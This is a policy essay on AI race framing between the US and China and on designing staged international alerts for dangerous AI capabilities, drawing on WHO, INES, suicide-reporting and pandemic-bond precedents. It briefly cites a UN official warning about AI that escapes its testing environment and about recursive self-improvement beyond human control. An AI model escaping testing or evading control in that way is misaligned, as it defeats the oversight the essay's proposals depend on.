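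*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once officials treat AI leadership as a matter of national security, an ordinary choice about regulation becomes a question of national survival. This framing is hard to answer on its own terms, because a senator who thinks a safety test is worth a three-month delay has to explain why she would risk losing to China.

These accounts overlap more than they seem to, since Transformer's article draws on a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, including Transformer's own editor. People can also profit from a true claim, and Chinese competition is real. Customers have been moving from expensive American models to cheaper Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But companies competing for customers is very different from two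 states racing to superintelligence.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. One reason to resist that idea, according to the Lawfare writers, is that AI competition has no finish line and rivals rapidly copy each other's knowledge. If so, a lead is worth less than the word "race" implies.

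The case for some policies depends on urgency. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises an Anthropic paper that said the United States had only a limited time to set the terms of the competition. If AI becomes decisive within a few years, denying China advanced chips may work, because China won't have time to make its own. If it takes more than a decade, the controls may mainly push China to build a chip industry that nobody can cut off. A state of emergency makes the shorter timeline seem natural without providing evidence for it.

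### Does fear make the public want a race?

People in the United States and China seem more cooperative than their governments. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment run in December 2025 in seven countries, including these two. Participants chose between invented policies whose features varied at random, to show which features attract support. People in all seven countries strongly supported regulating AI. They generally preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones, though how strongly varied by country and by use of AI.

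*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of nine countries, is less encouraging. It found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support military uses of it, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. One possible reason is a *security dilemma*, in which each side arms itself because it fears the other, and so makes the other more afraid. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may want their own army to have it before an enemy does. But people who rate the risks highly may simply think AI is more important than others do. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations or show that fear came first.

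Neither study tested whether calling AI a race changes what people want. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing all participants the same warning about AI, then telling half of them that countries need to agree on limits and the other half that their own country needs to stay ahead. If support for a treaty differed between the groups, the framing would be the cause.

### September 2026

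The same fears about AI produced very different demands within a fortnight.

| Date | Who spoke | What they wanted to protect | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief | Humanity | International red lines |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Humanity, and the American lead | Slower development and tighter limits on chips for China |
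| 13–14 September | President Trump | The American lead | No slowdown |
| 14 September | *China Daily* | China's place in AI and its governance | Talks between China and the US |
| 15 September | Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House | The American lead | No moratorium |
| 21 September | 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway | Human control of AI | A commitment to keep it |

Türk told the UN Human Rights Council that an AI that escapes its testing environment is too powerful (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). A week later, he wrote to governments and AI developers that the race towards more powerful AI was a step towards greater existential risks, and asked states and companies to meet urgently to govern the most advanced models (The Straits Times, *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*).

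*China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Trump dismissing the calls to slow AI as the work of "very negative forces". He said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". The report also quotes an editorial in *Global Times*, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, which called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" designed to curb China's AI and exclude it from global governance.

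The newspaper had some basis for this. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Chhabra (2025), who leads Anthropic's national security policy, had told US senators in December 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party wanted "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies. So anyone in Beijing who had followed the company would have known that it saw China as an adversary.

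Amodei's two demands are consistent. He believes a Chinese lead would be dangerous for the world, and a country with a larger lead can slow down for longer without being overtaken. For Beijing, though, the plan means staying behind so that American developers have time to be careful.

The two governments disagreed much more about the remedy than about the danger. On 14 September, the day these editorials appeared, a Chinese standards body published an updated AI safety framework. The framework said that AI was moving towards "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI, and that humans might not be able to control its speed and direction. Amodei had named the same problem. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports both the framework and an editorial in the state-owned *China Daily*, which compared the American plan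 to a club that writes its rules before inviting any guests. But the editorial said that China and the United States should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone.

Two days later, *Global Times* went further. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reported Chinese experts' view that Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who refuse share the goal of containing China. That may be true of some of them, but if slowing down and speeding up both count as containment, no American policy could prove the experts wrong.

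None of these positions was new. The White House had called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Global Times (2026) had complained in a June opinion piece that an "AI brake" would make the gap between leaders and latecomers permanent, after the leaders had enjoyed all the benefits of moving first. Both sides used the September warnings to repeat what they already believed, so there is little reason to think the warnings caused the rivalry.

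An earlier episode is better evidence that concern about danger can lead to national exclusion. In June the US government demanded, on national security grounds, that Anthropic stop all foreign nationals from using two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it took the models offline everywhere (Wang and Zhang, 2026, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*). Their *China Daily* article is hostile to Washington, so its account of US motives needs some caution. The order treated foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, as part of the threat.

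### What the governments did next

At the UN General Assembly, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said they fell short of the licensing, liability and halt to recursive self-improvement he wanted. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. By 28 September, heads of state had also issued a joint call for control of the most advanced models.

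On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", which suggests that Beijing was less keen on the dramatic name. Officials had been planning AI talks before the summit, so Amodei's essay probably didn't prompt them. Still, the agreement came eleven days after the hostile editorials, so harsh public words don't rule out cooperation.

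At home, Washington relied on promises from companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026).

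Giving the job to an intelligence chief rather than a science or safety official suggests that the White House sees AI mainly as a national security matter, but the appointment is weak evidence of what the group will do. The restraint announced on 30 November again came from companies, in the form of Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposed limits.

### Can alarm help rivals cooperate?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that as governments come to see uncontrolled AI as more harmful, more of them will find a moratorium attractive for selfish reasons. The paper cites the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the statement two months later that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the international network of AI safety institutes agreed in Seoul in 2024. But it acknowledges that concern doesn't necessarily change policy. Its examples of government action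 are summits and research institutes, which required far less of governments than a moratorium would.

The nuclear record supports both sides. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the United States and the Soviet Union so badly that within ten months they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both governments already understood the danger, each could detect most violations from a distance, and neither had to give up a lead.

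The American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy did much worse. The United States offered to give up its bombs once a system of controls was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. It was already working on a bomb during the talks and might have refused any plan. Still, its objection resembles China's in 2026, because in both cases the country that was ahead proposed rules that would preserve its advantage for a while.

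The ban on biological weapons shows that a leading state can give up a weapon before its rivals do. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty banning them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, and there were no treaty inspectors to discover it. American generals also thought biological weapons had limited military value, while officials in Washington do not think that about AI.

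Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, apply a strict standard and write that every attempt so far to make states treat nuclear weapons or climate change as a threat to all humanity has failed. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, thinks that nuclear powers would first have to repair relations and move towards "common security". But a hotline is useful even if both governments still put their own interests first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal for AI that needs even less trust, under which rival powers would coexist because each threatens to retaliate if the other attacks its essential AI infrastructure.

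### Would a neutral speaker be heard differently?

A warning is more convincing from someone who doesn't benefit from it. Suppose officials in Beijing think there is a 30% chance that a new AI capability is truly dangerous. They also think there is a 90% chance that an American developer would call for a slowdown if the danger is real and a 70% chance if it isn't, because a slowdown would protect the developer's lead either way. After such a call, they should raise their estimate only to 36%. Now suppose they think there is an 80% chance that an international panel would sound the alarm if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. The panel's alarm should raise their estimate to 63%, even though the panel is more likely than the developer to miss a real danger.

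The events of September are a partial test, because Türk and Guterres had no models to sell and no American lead to protect. Finland, Norway and 20 other countries adopted their declaration in the same week as Guterres's speech. That was easier for Finland and Norway than it would be for the United States, since neither has a leading AI developer to restrain. Trump still rejected international governance of AI. He objected to slowing down, and a more neutral speaker doesn't reduce what a country gives up by doing so.

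The United States may not regard an international body as neutral, either. It has left WHO, and critics of a new AI body could easily point to WHO's secrecy over its 2009 influenza committee. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen suggest that one group should decide whether there is an emergency and another should decide what to do about it. With AI, this could allow states to accept that a danger exists without accepting a remedy that favours a rival.

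SARS is the best evidence that an international body can influence a great power. After WHO criticised China in 2003 and warned travellers to stay away, the affected governments protested in public but also worked to meet WHO's criteria for lifting the warnings, because they wanted tourists and trade to return. WHO applied similar warnings to Canada. An AI body that asked American and Chinese developers to take the same precautions at the same time would at least avoid the complaint about the club, but it would have no travel warning to lift in return.

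## Can an AI alert bring help without advertising the danger?

To some extent it can, because an alert could reach the people able to repair a weakness a few days or weeks before it reaches criminals and rivals, and it could leave out most of what an imitator needs. But secrecy leaves some defenders uninformed, and it rarely lasts. Health, nuclear safety, journalism and insurance offer precedents for a more careful alert, though most have worked less well than their designers hoped.

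### Telling the people who can act first

WHO does a lot of its work before any declaration. WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) requires every state to have an office, called a national focal point, that WHO can reach at all times. When WHO hears a rumour of an outbreak, it asks the focal point to verify it, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. WHO can then warn other governments through a restricted website.

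PAHO (2020) counted 74 events of potential international concern in the Americas between July 2019 and June 2020, excluding those related to COVID-19. National authorities were the first source for 44 of them. In one group of 19 events, PAHO requested and obtained verification of 18. None of the 74 led to a declaration, so this channel evidently handles many events without a public alarm. But the count can't include outbreaks that governments managed to hide.

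WHO first alerted governments to the COVID-19 outbreak through the restricted site on 5 January 2020, 25 days before it declared an emergency. It published a public notice the same day, so the private channel gave governments no head start.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a system loosely based on how researchers report software flaws. A developer or outside researcher who finds a dangerous AI capability would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", such as the agencies responsible for power grids or public health, giving them as much time as possible before the news came out. In one of the paper's two invented examples, a developer finds before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government uses the same ability to protect critical infrastructure.

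Anthropic came closest to getting help without advertising the danger when it let selected companies use Claude Mythos Preview before announcing the model. The partners apparently did useful work in that time, but the secret lasted only weeks.

An international version could reveal to intelligence services that a new kind of cyberattack works, and some would welcome that information. Health alerts mostly don't have this problem, because no government wants an Ebola outbreak. The American proposal avoids it by putting the coordinator inside one government, but a hospital in Kenya would then depend on Washington's willingness to share. An international coordinator could instead send every government the protective steps and show the evidence behind them only to a small technical staff. Governments would then have to act on a warning they couldn't check, and rival governments may be unwilling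 to do that.

### Levels instead of one alarm

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) has seven levels. Each is meant to represent an event about ten times as severe as the one below, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* The country where an event happens rates it on three criteria. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) shows that these criteria did little to settle the accident's rating in the first days after the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011.

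| Criterion | What the authorities knew | Possible level |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people and the environment | Nothing about the size of the release | 0 to 7 |
| Damage to radiation barriers | Nothing certain about melting fuel | 0 to 5 |
| Loss of safety systems | Cooling had failed | 3 |
| Overall | | 3 to 7 |

On 18 March Japan provisionally rated the damage at INES level 5 (Dalton, 2011, *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5*). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* argued for level 6. On 12 April Japan raised its rating to 7, the level of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster (Dalton, 2011, *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*). A two-level rise implies an accident a hundred times as severe, but Japan had re-evaluated the same accident, not responded to a new disaster. The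 American Nuclear Society noted that the announcement still increased fears abroad that the situation could get worse.

A year after the Fukushima accident, Denis Flory, the IAEA's head of nuclear safety, said the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) had not played its part as a communication tool (Dalton, 2012, *INES 'Did Not Play Its Part' In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications*).

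Governments have an obvious reason to underrate their own accidents, but Japan had an innocent explanation for its low rating. The plant's instruments had lost power, so nobody could measure what was happening inside the reactors. People's safety also didn't depend on the rating. The IAEA advises against using INES to choose an emergency response, and by 12 March, six days before the level 5 rating, Japan had ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave.

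An AI alert could copy that separation, so a hospital gets its instructions while experts are still arguing about the level. It could also use the IAEA's suggested wording, "at least Level 3", when the facts are incomplete. The agency warns that delay feeds rumours, but also that frequent changes make people think nobody is in control.

Alert levels would allow a milder signal than a full emergency, but people could bargain over them. An AI developer might want a low level to avoid regulation, or a high one because it advertises a powerful product. An outside panel should therefore set the level, preferably according to what recipients need to do. "Repair this within ten days" is harder to boast about than "critical". Basing levels on the action needed would also avoid a problem with INES. The statistics blog Understanding Uncertainty found that the scale's technical definitions had little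 to do with the phrases given to the public.

### Limits on what the alert reveals

News reports that describe a suicide method are followed by more deaths by that method, so many countries have guidelines asking journalists to leave it out. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries that compared periods before and after such guidelines.

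Articles were 33% more likely to leave out the method after the guidelines, so if 30 in 100 had done so before, about 40 did afterwards. The effect on deaths is much less certain. Only three studies measured it, and together they suggest a 3% fall, though the plausible range runs from a 16% fall to an 11% rise.

The most famous success was in Vienna, where suicides and attempts on the underground railway had been rising since 1984. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention issued guidelines and persuaded newspapers to report less. The number fell from 19 in the first half of that year to three in the second, according to *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, and stayed low for years. Part of the drop could have been chance, because the numbers were small and the period before it was unusually bad, but chance is a poor explanation for why they stayed low. Still,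 *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* found no other test of reporting guidelines at a particular site.

Scotti Requena and colleagues report that Austria's results were best in regions where journalists worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. Results were worse in Canada, where some journalists opposed the guidelines. Several of these researchers also worked on the studies they reviewed, so they aren't neutral about why some guidelines succeeded. But it seems sensible for an AI body to agree on reporting rules with journalists before it has anything to announce.

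The drawback is that the public knows less about how serious the danger is, and defenders may know too little to fix it. *Suicide epidemics* also warns of the need to balance protecting vulnerable people against press freedom. That balance is harder with AI, because a reporter who investigates how a company lost control of its model is doing something useful. Guidelines could call for leaving out the steps of an attack but not the company's mistakes.

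### An alert that expires

An expiry rule does little if renewal becomes routine. WHO's temporary recommendations on polio expire after three months, but WHO has kept renewing them for twelve years, even though the Regulations also bar such recommendations from running past the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration.

Expiry would work better if renewal required new evidence. Suppose an outsider puts the chance that an AI danger is still serious at 50%, and a panel with a strict rule would renew the alert 90% of the time if the danger is serious and 30% of the time if it isn't. After a renewal, the outsider should raise her estimate to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30), or 75%. Her estimate would barely move if renewals happened almost regardless of the danger, as they do with polio.

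Under the strict rule, one time in ten the alert would lapse while the danger was still serious, and people would take the silence to mean the danger had passed. This is a particular risk with AI, since a stolen model doesn't disappear after three months the way an outbreak can. The panel could reduce the risk by publishing a short reason for each lapse, such as "most operators have made the repair".

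Secrecy can also have a time limit, like the deadlines security researchers set for software companies before publishing a flaw. An AI coordinator could be required to publish a private warning after a set time unless it can show that defenders need longer.

### Money agreed in advance

The World Bank set up its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016 because money to fight Ebola in West Africa had arrived so slowly. It had a cash fund and an insurance scheme worth up to $425 million. Investors provided most of the insurance money by buying bonds that paid high interest but would lose some or all of their value in a large enough outbreak.

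The facility's insurance paid out once, for COVID-19. The payment came only after the outbreak had met set conditions, and WHO's declaration was not one of them. The conditions included at least 250 deaths in poorer countries, at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, and accelerating case numbers.

| Date | Step | Days after the PHEIC |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Outbreak officially begins, for the bonds' purposes | −30 |
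| 30 January 2020 | WHO declares the emergency | 0 |
| 24 March | Compulsory 12-week wait ends | 54 |
| 31 March | Growth condition first met, though proving it takes two more weeks of data | 61 |
| 17 April | Outside firm confirms that all conditions are met | 78 |
| 27 April | Facility divides the money among 64 countries | 88 |
| 30 September | Last of the money transferred | 244 |

The payment was also small. All of the riskier $150 million class of insurance covered coronaviruses, but only a sixth of the safer $275 million class did, so the maximum payment was $195.84 million, or about $3 million per country. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank's Early Support to Addressing COVID-19* called the funding "small and not rapid".

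The insurance paid nothing to eastern DRC in 2018–2020, even though Ebola killed more than 2,000 people there, because too few people died in any second country to trigger a payout. Lawrence Summers, a former World Bank chief economist, called the facility "an embarrassing mistake", according to *The devil’s in the detail*.

Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, blames much of the delay on the growth condition. He can only guess why the designers included it, but one likely reason is cost. If there is a 20% chance of paying out $100 million, fair insurance costs about $20 million. A condition that halves the chance of a payout also halves the price, but half the outbreaks that would otherwise have qualified get no money. He adds that the 12 weeks may have been a compromise between speed and reliable data, since early case counts fluctuate.

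Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, according to the World Bank, and poor countries received almost twice that. Without a pandemic, donors would have paid investors and poor countries would have received nothing. *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020), from Bretton Woods Project, a group critical of the Bank, reported that investors had received almost $100 million by the end of February 2020. The Bank dropped its plans for a second bond sale.

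Automatic payment can be fast when the trigger is easy to measure. A Caribbean scheme that insures governments against earthquakes and storms pays within two weeks, according to *Innovative health financing for refugees*. AI misuse is harder to measure than a hurricane's wind speed, which instruments record within hours, because no instrument counts misuse and victims of cyberattacks often don't disclose them.

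The fastest large sums for Ebola in 2026 came from funds that already had money and an official authorised to spend it. The UN's relief chief released up to $60 million after five days. After 15 days, Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, offered up to $50 million from its First Response Fund, the most its chief executive could approve without the board (WAM's *Gavi commits US$ 50 million to Bundibugyo Ebolavirus vaccines, outbreak response* (2026)). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took 32 days to make $107 million available (The Straits Times' *US CDC activates US$107 million in emergency funding for Ebola response* (2026)).

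An AI fund would probably do best to copy Gavi. One official could pay for urgent repairs at hospitals and water companies up to a fixed limit, and a board would decide on anything larger. The money would go unspent in quiet years, and the official would sometimes spend it on a danger that never materialized. But the repairs would usually still be useful, and the fund could pay for them before anyone was harmed.

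### Protecting those who report

A developer that reports a dangerous capability could lose customers, face lawsuits or have its model banned. The US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to take two models offline will have strengthened developers' fear of a ban. Governments hide outbreaks for similar reasons, but the offer of subsidised meningitis vaccines seems to have made African countries more willing to report them.

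Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential system run by NASA have usually been able to avoid a penalty, unless the mistake involved an accident or a crime. A similar system for AI could promise developers that regulators won't use their reports against them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warns that companies may under-report if they are unsure whether the law protects them, and that outside researchers need a clear way to report what they find.

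If reporting a theft cancelled all liability, a company could save money on security and confess afterwards. Protection should therefore cover only the act of reporting, so that customers could still sue over the poor security that led to the theft. Penalties for staying silent, however, can lead companies to report everything. The paper cites the American hotline for images of child abuse, which has struggled to manage its reports.

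### An invented case: the stolen model

In this invented example, a developer discovers that thieves have copied one of its models. The developer's tests show that the model can help moderately skilled criminals attack the computers of hospitals and water companies. The developer can't switch off the stolen copy. It reports the theft to an international coordinator, which confirms the danger on day 0.

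| Audience | Public declaration | Staged alert |
|---|---|---|
| Other developers | Day 0: whose model it was and that it helps with attacks | Day 0: which kinds of misuse to watch for and a request to check their own security, but no test scores |
| Governments | Day 0: the declaration, with general advice | Day 0: protective steps and a contact for questions. The developer's own government also sees the evidence |
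| Infrastructure operators | Day 0: the same headline as everyone else, then repair instructions later that day | Day 0: repair instructions, in order of urgency, and an offer of money |
| The public | Day 0: an AI emergency exists | Day 10: what happened, what operators have done and when the alert expires |

Whether the staged alert does better depends mostly on who receives it. Suppose repairs take ten days once an operator has the instructions, and the thieves attack two unprotected operators a day. After the public hears the news, imitators using other models attack six more a day.

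| What happens | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Public declaration on day 0 | 10 days × 8 = 80 |
| Staged alert reaches every operator and stays private | 10 days × 2 = 20 |
| Staged alert reaches every operator but leaks on day 4 | 4 days × 2, then 6 days × 8 = 56 |
| Staged alert stays private but misses small operators until day 10 | 10 days × 2, then 10 days × 8 = 100 |

Even if the staged alert leaks after four days, it still does better than a public declaration, because operators have had four days to work on repairs. But if the coordinator forgets the small operators, the total is worse than under a public declaration, since attackers can turn to whoever is still unprotected. Big hospitals would be safer, but small clinics would be attacked more. That might still be worth it if an attack on a big hospital does far more harm than one on a small clinic.

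The coordinator could reach small clinics through their software suppliers, which can often install a repair automatically without explaining much about why. Because criminals can find the flaw by studying the repair, the suppliers would need to release it everywhere at about the same time. The coordinator should write the public notice on day 0 and publish it as soon as the story leaks, because by then silence would mainly keep ordinary users from protecting themselves.

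The plan gets harder if the developer's government suspects that another state stole the model. It may refuse to let the coordinator warn that state, even though hospitals there are as exposed as anyone's. The coordinator could still send the repair through the suppliers, but the excluded government would eventually find out, and might then not report the next time a model is stolen from its own country.
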